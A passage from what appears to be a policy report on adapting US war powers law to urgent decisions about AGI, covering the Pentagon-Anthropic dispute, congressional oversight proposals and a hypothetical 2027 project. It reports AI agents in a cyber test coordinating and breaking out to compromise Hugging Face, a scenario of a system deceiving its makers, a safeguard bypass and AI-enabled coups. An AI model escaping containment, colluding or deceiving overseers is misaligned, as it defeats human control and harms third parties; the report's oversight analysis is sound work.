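Participants in the Brookings session doubted that Congress would soon replace the whole law. They preferred separate changes that could be added to the annual defense bill, such as a shorter time limit, a definition of hostilities, a stronger funding cutoff and a right to sue. Bridgeman suggested leaving Iran out of the text or delaying the effective date, so that members of the president's party could vote for the changes without rebuking him. None of these changes would create a new consultation committee, which is reasonable because the main problem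 in the war was not a lack of members of Congress for the president to consult.

Executive Functions argues for keeping parts of the 1973 law. The law's deadline gave the war's critics a date to organize around, and its procedures forced repeated votes, which became harder for some Republicans as the war grew less popular. Susan Collins, who faced re-election in November, had switched sides by the end of April. These effects are small, but the 2014 bill would remove the deadline and the House's fast track that helped produce them.

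The administration also kept its reasoning secret. In a June 7 letter published by Sen. Kaine's office (2026), senators asked Trump to release the Justice Department opinion behind his claim that hostilities had ended. A drafter could require the president to publish any such opinion he relies on to go past a deadline.

Anderson found a simpler defect in the 1973 law, which requires a Senate committee to report a concurrent resolution within 15 days but does not clearly let any senator force the resolution out of committee if it is not reported. Newer procedures give members that right explicitly. He also proposed using a concurrent resolution to authorize a lawsuit in the name of Congress, which has never sued over a war.

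In November, Democrats won both chambers. Reason cited exit polls in which 62 percent of voters considered the war a mistake. Anderson calculates that the new majorities will still lack the votes to end a filibuster or override a veto, so he expects opponents to need Republican help and a bill that Trump needs to sign. The same bipartisan coalition did this once before. After Trump vetoed the Yemen resolution in 2019, it added limits on some military activities to later defense bills, and he signed them.

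## Urgent decisions about AGI and who takes them now

Some definitions of AGI require more than matching people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" but did not define the term, just as it had left "hostilities" undefined in the War Powers Resolution of 1973. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the provision. The lack of a definition does little harm there because the law requires only plans and a report.

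Governments have little experience of urgent decisions about AGI, so any list of them has to draw on scenarios and disputes over existing systems. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, Chinese spies steal a leading American company's model, and the president responds with cyberattacks. Months later, a leaked memo reveals that the company's newest system may be deceiving its makers. A committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 on whether to keep using the system. The scenario has a different ending for each result and never gives Congress a vote.

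### Who could give the order today

The table lists the main decisions a government might face within hours or weeks. Companies can take several of them without asking anyone.

| Decision | Who could order it | Authority | What Congress must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The developer | None needed | Nothing |
| Halting a training run | The developer, or possibly the president | For the president, emergency powers over communications, untested on AI | Nothing beyond a public proclamation |
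| Letting a system automate AI research | The developer | None needed | Nothing |
| Using a system for military or intelligence work | The secretary of defense or the head of the agency | Command, budget and purchasing powers | Significant intelligence activities; sensitive military cyber operations, within 48 hours |
| Responding to the theft of a model | The president | Criminal law, sanctions, cyber operations or covert action | Depends on the response |
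| Taking control of a company | The president, if a statute allows it | No general statute | Depends on the statute |
| Shutting a system down | Whoever runs the computers it is on | Ownership or contract | Nothing, unless the government formally excludes the supplier |

The government's access to new models depends on the developers' consent. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for security risks before release under voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Some people involved had wanted to make this early access mandatory. The final text, quoted in Axios' *Trump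 dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

The 30 days are counted back from a planned public release, so a company that kept a model to itself and used it to automate AI research might never be invited to share it under the order.

A president who wanted to halt a training run against the developer's wishes would have to rely on a broad reading of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president who has proclaimed a state or threat of war close any "facility or station for wire communication". It is unclear whether a data center is one. The Act also lets Congress end this power early by concurrent resolution, but *Chadha* probably made that provision unenforceable.

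The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on these waivers among the notable parts of the 2026 defense act. Under the U.S. Code's *Funding of intelligence activities*, intelligence agencies may generally spend appropriated funds on an activity only if Congress specifically authorized those funds for it. The CIA may also draw on a contingency reserve after notifying the relevant congressional committees. An agency could probably still buy a new AI model with money for an existing program, so the rule doesn't ensure that Congress hears about a large jump in what the program can do.

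#### Theft

The 2026 defense act also directed the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. If a theft happens, what the president must tell Congress depends on how he responds. If he orders a covert action, he could limit the briefing to the Gang of Eight. If he orders a sensitive military cyber operation, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees within 48 hours afterward. If he imposes sanctions, the emergency powers law directs him to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance." The War Powers Resolution uses the same phrase, and the requirement is just as easy to avoid here.

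The government first has to learn of the theft. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. The reports go to state officials, and none of these laws requires anyone to tell Congress. California's law counts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had secretly stolen its weights might not have to report it under that clause.

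#### Control and shutdown

In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman needed authority from Congress to seize steel mills, even to keep steel flowing during the Korean War. A president who took over an AI company would face the same objection. The Defense Production Act gives the president a weaker power, to make companies accept defense orders and fill them first. It is unclear whether he could use it to make a developer remove restrictions from a model.

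A government-run AGI project would need money from Congress, but it could move most of the decisions in the table into the executive branch and classify them. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that this could lead to a seizure of power, because leaders with sole control of very capable systems could use them to replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal would normally stop it. They recommend closer oversight of advanced projects, with technical experts working for the legislature as well as the executive.

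Shutting down a system may take separate decisions by its developer and the government. A developer can turn off the copies on computers it controls, but it may have no access to copies inside classified networks. The government can stop using its own copies and leave the developer's running.

### What Congress has asked for so far

The steering committee that Congress created in the 2026 defense act is the closest thing in federal law to a standing body on AGI. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). The enacted version dropped AGI from the title but kept it among the committee's duties. The committee's members include the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the deputy heads of the armed services and several under secretaries.

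The committee must forecast how AI could reach AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and propose ways to ensure that humans can override the systems the military uses. It must meet at least once every three months and report to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027. The unclassified part of the report must be public. The committee's legal mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

Like the 2014 bill's consultation committee, it consists mostly of people who hold specified offices. But every named member works for the Pentagon, and none sits in Congress. The law gives them no say over what a private developer does and doesn't require anyone to convene them in an emergency.

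A neighboring section requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the assessment standards will cover performance, testing, security and ethics. Both sections inform Congress about policy on a timetable of years.

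Several bills would go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described a House bill from July as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. That power would change the table above more than anything in the defense act, since an official could then say no to a developer. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including the incident-reporting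 rules.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, the day before the bombing of Iran began, the government made an urgent decision about a leading AI developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events in detail.

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law.

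Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on February 24 and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

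At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

The paperwork came afterward. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, supplied a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received a notice the next day but did not see the determination until March 19, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

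#### The notice to Congress

Hegseth relied on two purchasing laws. One covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and the other, from 2018, covers information technology across the government. Both require a written finding that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would do. Officials must also notify Congress and explain which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Neither law requires officials to ask Congress for its advice or approval.

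The Pentagon used a shortcut in the 2018 law that lets an official exclude a supplier first and hear its side later if the official finds that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action.

*Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that by the evening of March 5, the Pentagon had notified House and Senate leaders and several committees, including those on appropriations, the armed services and intelligence. Those leaders and the senior members of those three committees would hold 16 of the 20 seats on the 2014 bill's consultation committee. The notices therefore reached the right people, but they came days after the public announcement and contained little information. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were "not reasonably available." The California court found that the six notices it examined, all sent to congressional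 committees, were identical and discussed no alternatives. It also noted that Congress had not asked for more information.

#### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She read the law on national security systems as covering covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also treated the empty notices to Congress as a serious violation, because officials are required to explain the alternatives so that they will consider them.

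In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law and refused to suspend the designation. It acknowledged that what counts as urgent enough to justify the shortcut is a "novel and difficult" question. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

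On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had sometimes stopped Claude from doing government work, and that a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform. Judge Lin had given such evidence less weight. She found that Claude had refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that it was undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

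On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

The designation was a decision about buying software, and nobody involved described Claude as AGI. It is still useful evidence, because the executive invoked urgency against a leading developer and Congress had a statutory right to an explanation. Congress got a form letter and did not pursue the matter.

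### How these decisions differ from a decision to use force

A decision to let a system automate AI research is easier to hide than a war. Congress and the public knew about the bombing of Iran within hours, whatever the administration chose to report. Outsiders can see a data center and estimate its power use, but they can't tell from that what its computers are doing. The public knew about the Anthropic dispute because both sides talked to the press and Hegseth announced the result himself. If he had settled a similar dispute quietly, members of Congress might have learned of it only from the notice.

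The need for secrecy also lasts longer with an advanced AI model than with a military raid. A president planning a raid needs to keep it secret until the aircraft arrive, but most of the reason for secrecy ends then. A model's design remains valuable to a rival for as long as the rival lacks it, and a company also has commercial reasons to protect it. Officials could therefore claim for months that telling Congress was too dangerous, whereas the 2014 bill's three-day delay is based on the assumption that the need for secrecy soon passes.

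Some AI decisions are easier to undo than an attack. A developer that halts a training run can usually save its work and resume later, losing time and money. But nobody can recover a model once it has been stolen and copied, or once a company has published its weights. Removing a system that an organization depends on is possible but slow. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to do it, after declaring the risk unacceptable. So a mistaken pause is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, although a pause could also do harm if a rival used the time to catch up.

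Private firms matter far more in decisions about AGI than in decisions about war. The president commands the armed forces and the government owns most of their weapons, whereas companies own the leading AI models and employ the people who understand them. Until its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, according to Tiron. Hegseth told the company that its competitors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He was right that a supplier's refusal can limit what the military does.

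That dependence has limits, because the California court found that once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see how the military uses it. A developer's power to refuse is therefore greatest before delivery. The government also still needed the company after the dispute. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, on April 7 and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around that time.

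#### How long a decision can wait

The time available to decide varies more for AI than for uses of force. If a thief is copying a model, or a system is acting against its operators' instructions, officials may have minutes or hours. They would have far longer to decide whether to start a training run, because a developer must first assemble the computers and data. Hegseth set his three-day deadline himself, in a negotiation that had gone on for months, and Judge Lin found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing.

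Recent events suggest that AI moves faster than the government. Anthropic's models for national security users became available to the Pentagon in March 2025, and less than a year later the military relied on them heavily. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald reported that Mythos raised fears in Washington about cybersecurity. Trump's order on testing came eight weeks after Mythos was announced, which was quick for a federal policy, but the order was voluntary and agencies were already using the model.

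Other parts of government were slower. The steering committee's report is due more than 13 months after Congress asked for it. The California court took six months to rule on the designation, and the appeals court took nearly seven.

Automated AI research could make those delays matter much more. In *AI 2027*, the most advanced system makes about a year of progress every week. At that rate, roughly four years of progress would happen during a 30-day pre-release review, and the model would be obsolete before the review ended. The figure is a forecast about one imagined company, and slower progress would leave more time. But a government that waited for a model's public release to review it would start after most of that research had happened.

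## Which features would work for AGI decisions

Some features of the war powers bills would suit decisions about AGI better than they suit war. A fixed group of congressional leaders with its own technical staff would be useful, and so would approvals that expire. The one-week trigger would be useless. The automatic funding cutoff could work for a government-funded project, but Congress would have to rewrite it so that stopping the project did not also stop the guarding of the system.

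Legal scholars have proposed adapting the law on war and covert action to advanced AI. None of the proposals described below compares the 2014 and 2021 bills feature by feature, so the later judgments about which features would work for AGI decisions are inferences from the bills' wording and from how similar rules have worked in war.

### Published proposals

The closest proposal to a war powers law for AI comes from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former National Security Council lawyer. In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) starts from two laws that hold presidents responsible for risky decisions, the War Powers Resolution and the covert action statute. Before an agency used a high-risk AI tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination." In it, the president would describe the tool, name the agency that may use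 it, and conclude that its use is lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk. The president would then have to notify certain congressional committees within a short period, but Congress would not vote on the tool.

Deeks's 2025 book also proposed a Joint Committee on AI and a notification rule modeled on the War Powers Resolution, according to *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel 2025). Faiza Patel, who co-directs a national security program at the Brennan Center, thought such reporting would improve on current practice but doubted that the models fit. They presume "a discrete set of identifiable actions," she wrote, whereas a system that supports battlefield command may run continuously. She also asked whether members of Congress and their staffs could evaluate what they received.

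Deeks wrote her book on the assumption that AGI was not imminent. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about the book, discusses what happens if that assumption is wrong. Deeks expected the problems it describes to get worse, with more power for the agencies that control AGI and a Congress too divided and short of resources to regulate them easily. Rozenshtein asked whether Congress would restrain anything while both parties believe the United States is in a race with China. Deeks conceded that it might not, and put some of her hope in cautious allies whose cooperation the United States needs.

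Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose requiring governments to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure. They modeled the rule on American covert action reporting, including the Gang of Eight. Of the six national oversight bodies they compared, only the American intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give the British and Australian committees access to secrets also keep them from examining ongoing operations.

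In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI proposes that Congress decide on certain government uses of AI rather than only be informed about them. Congress would ban the government from using AI in functions that are easy to abuse, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, until it passed a law approving a particular system. He compares this to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, because if one AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

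In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give a reason unrelated to domestic abuse of power, which is that a rival might attack first if it expects American AI to threaten its survival. They look for ways the United States could show that it would not use AI this way, and they include war powers among the institutions it might change. A committee that meets in secret would do little to reassure a rival. A public law requiring a vote might do more, although Congress could repeal it.

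### The group and its staff

**A consultation group whose members are set by the offices they hold would work for AGI decisions with small changes.** The 2014 bill already requires regular consultation on "significant matters of foreign policy and national security," which would cover AGI without amendment. Malik and colleagues point out that the same AI cyber operation goes to the intelligence committees if it is a covert action and to the defense committees if the military runs it. A joint consultation committee would solve this problem because it includes the leaders of both, so a president could not choose which of them to consult by choosing which agency runs the operation.

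The list lacks anyone who oversees private developers. The Commerce Department tests new models, but the commerce committees have no seats. Adding their senior members from both chambers would raise the total from 20 to 24. That would make a leak slightly more likely, but companies own most of the relevant systems, and the present list leaves out the members who know those companies best.

**A permanent cleared staff would also work for AGI decisions, but it would need technical skill.** Baker and Hamilton were willing to drop the staff in 2009. For AGI it may be the most important part of the committee, because senators can't judge from a briefing whether a system will stay within its limits, while they can form a view on whether to bomb a country without an engineer's help. The staff would have to read test results and logs, know which tests are missing, and explain all this to members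 who have only ten minutes.

O'Keefe proposes something close to this, a Congressional AI Research Office with cleared staff and secure computers. Each party would have its own experts, alongside some shared nonpartisan ones. He doesn't want Congress to rely on the executive branch's testing center, because the executive would be asking for approval. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan offered an amendment on the Pentagon's preparations for AGI that includes one possible way to define technical skill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require at least half of the technical staff to have graduate training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. It would also send staff to AI companies for at least 90 days at a time. Congress could copy the first rule. Sending staff to companies would keep their skills current, but some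 would then be judging firms they had just worked for.

The staff would also need the right to ask questions. Malik and colleagues want the oversight body to hold closed-session interviews with the technical people who reviewed a system. They argue that a false account is easier to put in a written notice than to sustain through repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight. The Anthropic dispute gives it some support, since one follow-up question would have exposed the Pentagon's identical notices as empty.

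Even good staff couldn't always find out why these systems behave as they do, because the engineers who build them often can't explain it. Deeks told Rozenshtein and colleagues that regular questions from Congress would at least encourage agencies to build systems that produce explanations, but she added that the explanations might be fabricated.

### What should trigger the duty

A trigger based on duration would not work for AGI decisions, because releasing a model's weights takes minutes and is irreversible, while a harmless training run can last for months.

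Drafters have suggested several replacements. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers can measure computing power in advance, but it doesn't show what they will let the system do. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon define tiers of AGI by capability, including deception, cyber skills and the ability to do AI research. Capability is more directly related to the danger, but the agency that wants to proceed would usually run the tests. The one-week rule has the same main weakness, since it depends on the president's own estimate.

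A list of acts would be harder to avoid. It might include:

- letting a system above a set capability plan and run AI research without people approving each plan;
- giving a system authority to start cyber or physical attacks;
- moving a powerful model's weights out of the facility approved for them;
- ordering a private developer to halt, change or hand over a system.

Deeks also proposes a list, but of tools, including any that could start an armed conflict, use force or lead directly to someone's detention. A list of acts partly answers Patel's objection, because even if the system runs continuously, an official still has to decide to connect it to a weapon or to stop reviewing its plans. But a list of acts doesn't help with gradual change. Reviewers who approve hundreds of plans a day may stop reading them long before anyone formally ends the review.

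The duty to consult should begin when someone authorizes the act. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that if it began only after an internal finding about the system, the executive could avoid the duty by never making the finding. Presidents avoided the War Powers Resolution's clock in much the same way.

The list would also need a narrow exemption for testing. O'Keefe would approve testing and development in advance, because agencies can't propose a system they haven't built. That is sensible for police software, but with AGI, development may be the dangerous part, and a project that let a system run its own research could describe all of that research as development. Congress could limit the exemption to tests that have an end date and whose results are not used to train the next system.

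### Notice, votes and silence

**Notice within three days would work with changes.** A research program needs secrecy for much longer than three days, so letting the president delay notice by that long would do little to protect it. The president should tell the committee about planned acts beforehand. If there is a theft or a system escapes control, he should tell the four party leaders the same day and the rest of the committee within three days.

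Malik and colleagues argue that American law is too lax about cyber operations, since the Pentagon reports them in quarterly briefings but must report some lethal operations within 48 hours. They leave out the separate 48-hour rule for sensitive military cyber operations, so the gap is smaller than they suggest. But they are right that a quarterly summary can't show who authorized a particular system. The 2014 bill has the same fault because its meetings are two months apart. Deeks would require that committees be kept "fully and currently informed" of significant failures and changes in use, as they must be for covert action.

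**A required vote would work with larger changes.** Congress votes in public, so a resolution to approve a secret project could reveal it. The resolution prescribed in the 2014 bill would limit what is revealed, because it identifies the action only by the date of a classified report. From a similar resolution, a rival would learn that a project existed but little else. As in war, every member should be able to read the report before voting. Members would also need to be able to add conditions, in a classified annex if necessary, because an unconditional approval could cover whatever the system became.

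Neither default carries over unchanged to AGI decisions. Both war powers bills concern a president who wants to act and a Congress that may want him to stop, but with AI, the president may be the one who stops something.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic trained a new filter to block that method and restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. If such orders ended by default after 20 days, this one would have lapsed on July 2 unless Congress had approved it.

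That would be a good result only if the danger was real. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* warns that if presidents keep an unrestricted export control power, they will use it to bypass any new AI law.

The default should be whichever outcome is easier to reverse. If Congress does nothing, a system should not start running its own research, a model's weights should stay where they are, and an emergency halt should usually remain in force. The developer should get written reasons for a halt at once and a prompt hearing, so that officials can't use it as a punishment.

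Congress has considered the opposite default for AI chips. According to Lawfare, a House committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to adversaries much as it can block arms sales. The vote shows that members of both parties will support congressional review. But if the bill closely follows the process for arms sales, Congress would have to override a veto to block an export that the president was determined to allow.

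A default to stop also needs an emergency exception, and presidents would probably use that exception often. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare expect fast-moving AI threats to increase reliance on emergency powers.

### The funding cutoff

**An automatic funding cutoff would work for AGI decisions only when the project is publicly funded, and even then it would need major changes.** Section 108 of the 2021 bill would make spending illegal, so its effect depends on who is paying. It would have the most force against a project the government owned and staffed, because officials would have to sign for power, equipment and labor at some personal risk.

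An American AGI project would probably rely on contracts with private companies. *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (Axios, 2025), an interview with members of a commission that advises Congress on China, gives Apollo and the Manhattan Project as models for such a project, "all contracts with industry." A funding cutoff could stop the government from paying a contractor, but a contractor that owned the model and the data center could continue with its own money or another customer's. The cutoff would not affect a company that had never taken public money.

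To bind companies, Congress would have to prohibit the act itself. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill prohibits releasing powerful models until they have gone through government testing, and it fines developers for each day they violate the rules. A deadline could work the same way, making it illegal to run the covered system after that date, regardless of who paid for it. O'Keefe would add civil and criminal penalties for federal employees who willfully use an unapproved system and for vendors who willfully help them. The threat to vendors could matter more than the threat to officials, because a company's lawyers have less reason to trust a president's assurance that everything is legal. Prosecution would still be up to the Justice Department, as it is under the Antideficiency Act.

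A direct prohibition would be safer than a ban on new spending for public projects too. By the time a project asks to automate its research, the government may already have bought the chips and trained the model. The remaining costs are mostly electricity and staff time, and a contract for computing power may be prepaid, so a ban on new spending might not stop the automation.

#### Stopping without losing control

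The 2021 bill allows ten extra days because troops can't leave a battlefield at once. A computer program can stop in minutes, but a bare funding cutoff would also end pay for the guards, the engineers who watch for intruders and the researchers who check what the system has done. If they went home, nobody would be defending the servers that hold the system's weights.

A July 2026 incident shows why those people matter most just after something goes wrong. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber test found a way to communicate, and some broke out onto the open internet. About 700 compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. In a publicly funded project, the investigators could have had to go home if a spending deadline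 had fallen during those four days.

Perez compares AI with older machines that people must stop in the right way. Anyone can stop an escalator with a button, but operators must shut down a chemical plant in sequence because a sudden stop can cause an accident. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume. The 2021 bill leaves the same gaps for war, but armies already have procedures for withdrawal.

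A rule to match the ten days would need three time limits:

1. Within hours, the forbidden activity ends. Operators save the system's state, stop its experiments and revoke its access to networks and passwords.
2. Within ten days, staff search for copies, preserve the logs, move any defensive work that other agencies rely on, and certify to the committee that they have finished.
3. For as long as the weights exist, money remains available to guard them and to investigate what the system did.

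The ten days are a starting point. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and a system that many agencies already depended on might need a similar period. A project that had just begun should not get that long, because its developers could use the time to finish it.

Congress could also redirect a project's resources when it stops the work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move computing power and staff to safety research, defenses or useful applications. A project that kept its budget would have less reason to resist a stop, and its experts would stay. But researchers often study a system's safety by running it, so a project could continue its old work and call it safety research. Congress could prohibit the project from training a more capable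 successor and have the committee's staff check that it complies.

Deeks told Rozenshtein and colleagues that Congress could cut off money for a faulty system until its makers fixed it. Repair is a better condition for restarting than a set date because it depends on evidence. But Congress would have to pass a separate cutoff for each system and get it past a veto. A standing rule could use the same condition and avoid both problems.

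### Approvals that expire

**Requiring each approval to have a stated mission and an expiry date would work for AGI decisions with little change.** Without these limits, officials could stretch an approval for one model to cover its successors, much as presidents stretched the 2001 authorization. The main change should be a shorter period. The 2021 bill allows two years, but the military came to rely heavily on Claude in less than one. Six months would be reasonable for a system that does its own research.

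An approval would need to describe the mission in more detail than it does in war. O'Keefe suggests that it name the system, its users, its purpose and the changes that officials may make without asking again. For example, officials could make security fixes on their own but would need new approval for a riskier use. This approach is harder to apply to automated research, because the purpose of that research is to change the system. The approval could therefore also end as soon as tests showed that the system had reached the next tier of capability.

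Drafters should specify whether duties or approvals expire. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 in which the duties on developers of the most advanced models would lapse after three years. If Congress did nothing, those developers would be freed from the rules, whereas if an approval lapsed, the approved work would have to stop.

### A classified project in June 2027

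Suppose that on June 1, 2027, the leaders of a classified Pentagon project ask for permission to let their newest model run AI research. The model would design experiments, carry them out and use the results to train its successor, while people reviewed a weekly summary. A company owns the model and the data center, and the Pentagon pays for the work. Intelligence agencies report that a Chinese laboratory is about to do the same. The defense secretary approves the request that day.

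The case is hypothetical, but people are already planning for parts of it. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon assess a centralized, highly secure AGI project of its own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to make a government-run project safer. The Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, but it also notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's testing had shown no recent speedup in AI progress.

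Neither bill would apply as written, because there is no fighting. The table replaces the bills' triggers with the list of acts above and keeps their timetables. It also assumes that the president claims every delay and emergency exception the rules allow.

| Date | Committee design (2014 bill) | Cutoff design (2021 bill) | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Research starts; the president claims secrecy | Research starts; the president claims an emergency | The committee and its staff see the plan and test results; research starts under limits |
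| June 4 | Last day to consult and report | Notice already due, on June 3 | Approval measure can reach the floor |
| June 8 | No new duty | Full report and request for approval due | Debate continues |
| June 15 | No new duty | Research continues | Research stops unless Congress has approved it |
| June 21 | No new duty | Research stops; funding ends, apart from up to 10 days to wind down | Wind-down under way |
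| July 1 | Resolution of approval due | Last day of wind-down | Wind-down ended June 25; money for guarding continues |
| July 8 | Resolution can reach the floor, with no date for a vote | Funding barred | Funding for research barred |

**The committee design** would put the project before 20 members by June 4. Democrats will control both chambers in 2027, so a Democratic Speaker would chair the committee. Members could ask who has the power to halt the system and what would make them use it, and a good question might lead the Pentagon to add a safeguard. They could not stop the research, and most could not discuss it with anyone. By July 8 the system would have been working for 37 days. If it tripled the speed of research, it would have done nearly four months of work at the old pace. At the speed imagined in *AI 2027*, it would have done work that used to take more than five years. Even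 if Congress then rejected the resolution, the research could continue.

**The cutoff design** should stop the project before it starts, because a rival's research is not a sudden attack. The president's lawyers would probably call that research an immediate threat and claim the 20 days. During that time the system might train a successor, which would still exist on June 21. The Pentagon would have to stop paying, but the company could continue in its own data center. The design also has no fast track for approvals, so 41 senators could end the project even if majorities in both chambers thought it vital. That could do harm if the intelligence about China was right.

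The combined design takes the committee and staff from the 2014 bill and the default and expiry date from the 2021 bill. Normally the project would have to give the committee its plan two weeks before starting. In this example, the president certifies in writing that the research can't wait, so it begins on June 1, but the system may not train a successor or have outside network access. Both chambers consider approval on a fast track, with three days in committee and a vote by June 14. If Congress does nothing, the research is prohibited for both the company and the Pentagon, and the president has no bill to veto. If Congress approves the research, the approval expires in six months.

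This would handle the case better than either bill alone, mainly because training a successor, the irreversible step, could not begin until Congress voted. But members would have only two weeks to judge a technical question during an apparent race with China, and they might well approve almost anything. Fisher's objection to rushed votes on Iraq would apply in full.

### The case that neither design fits

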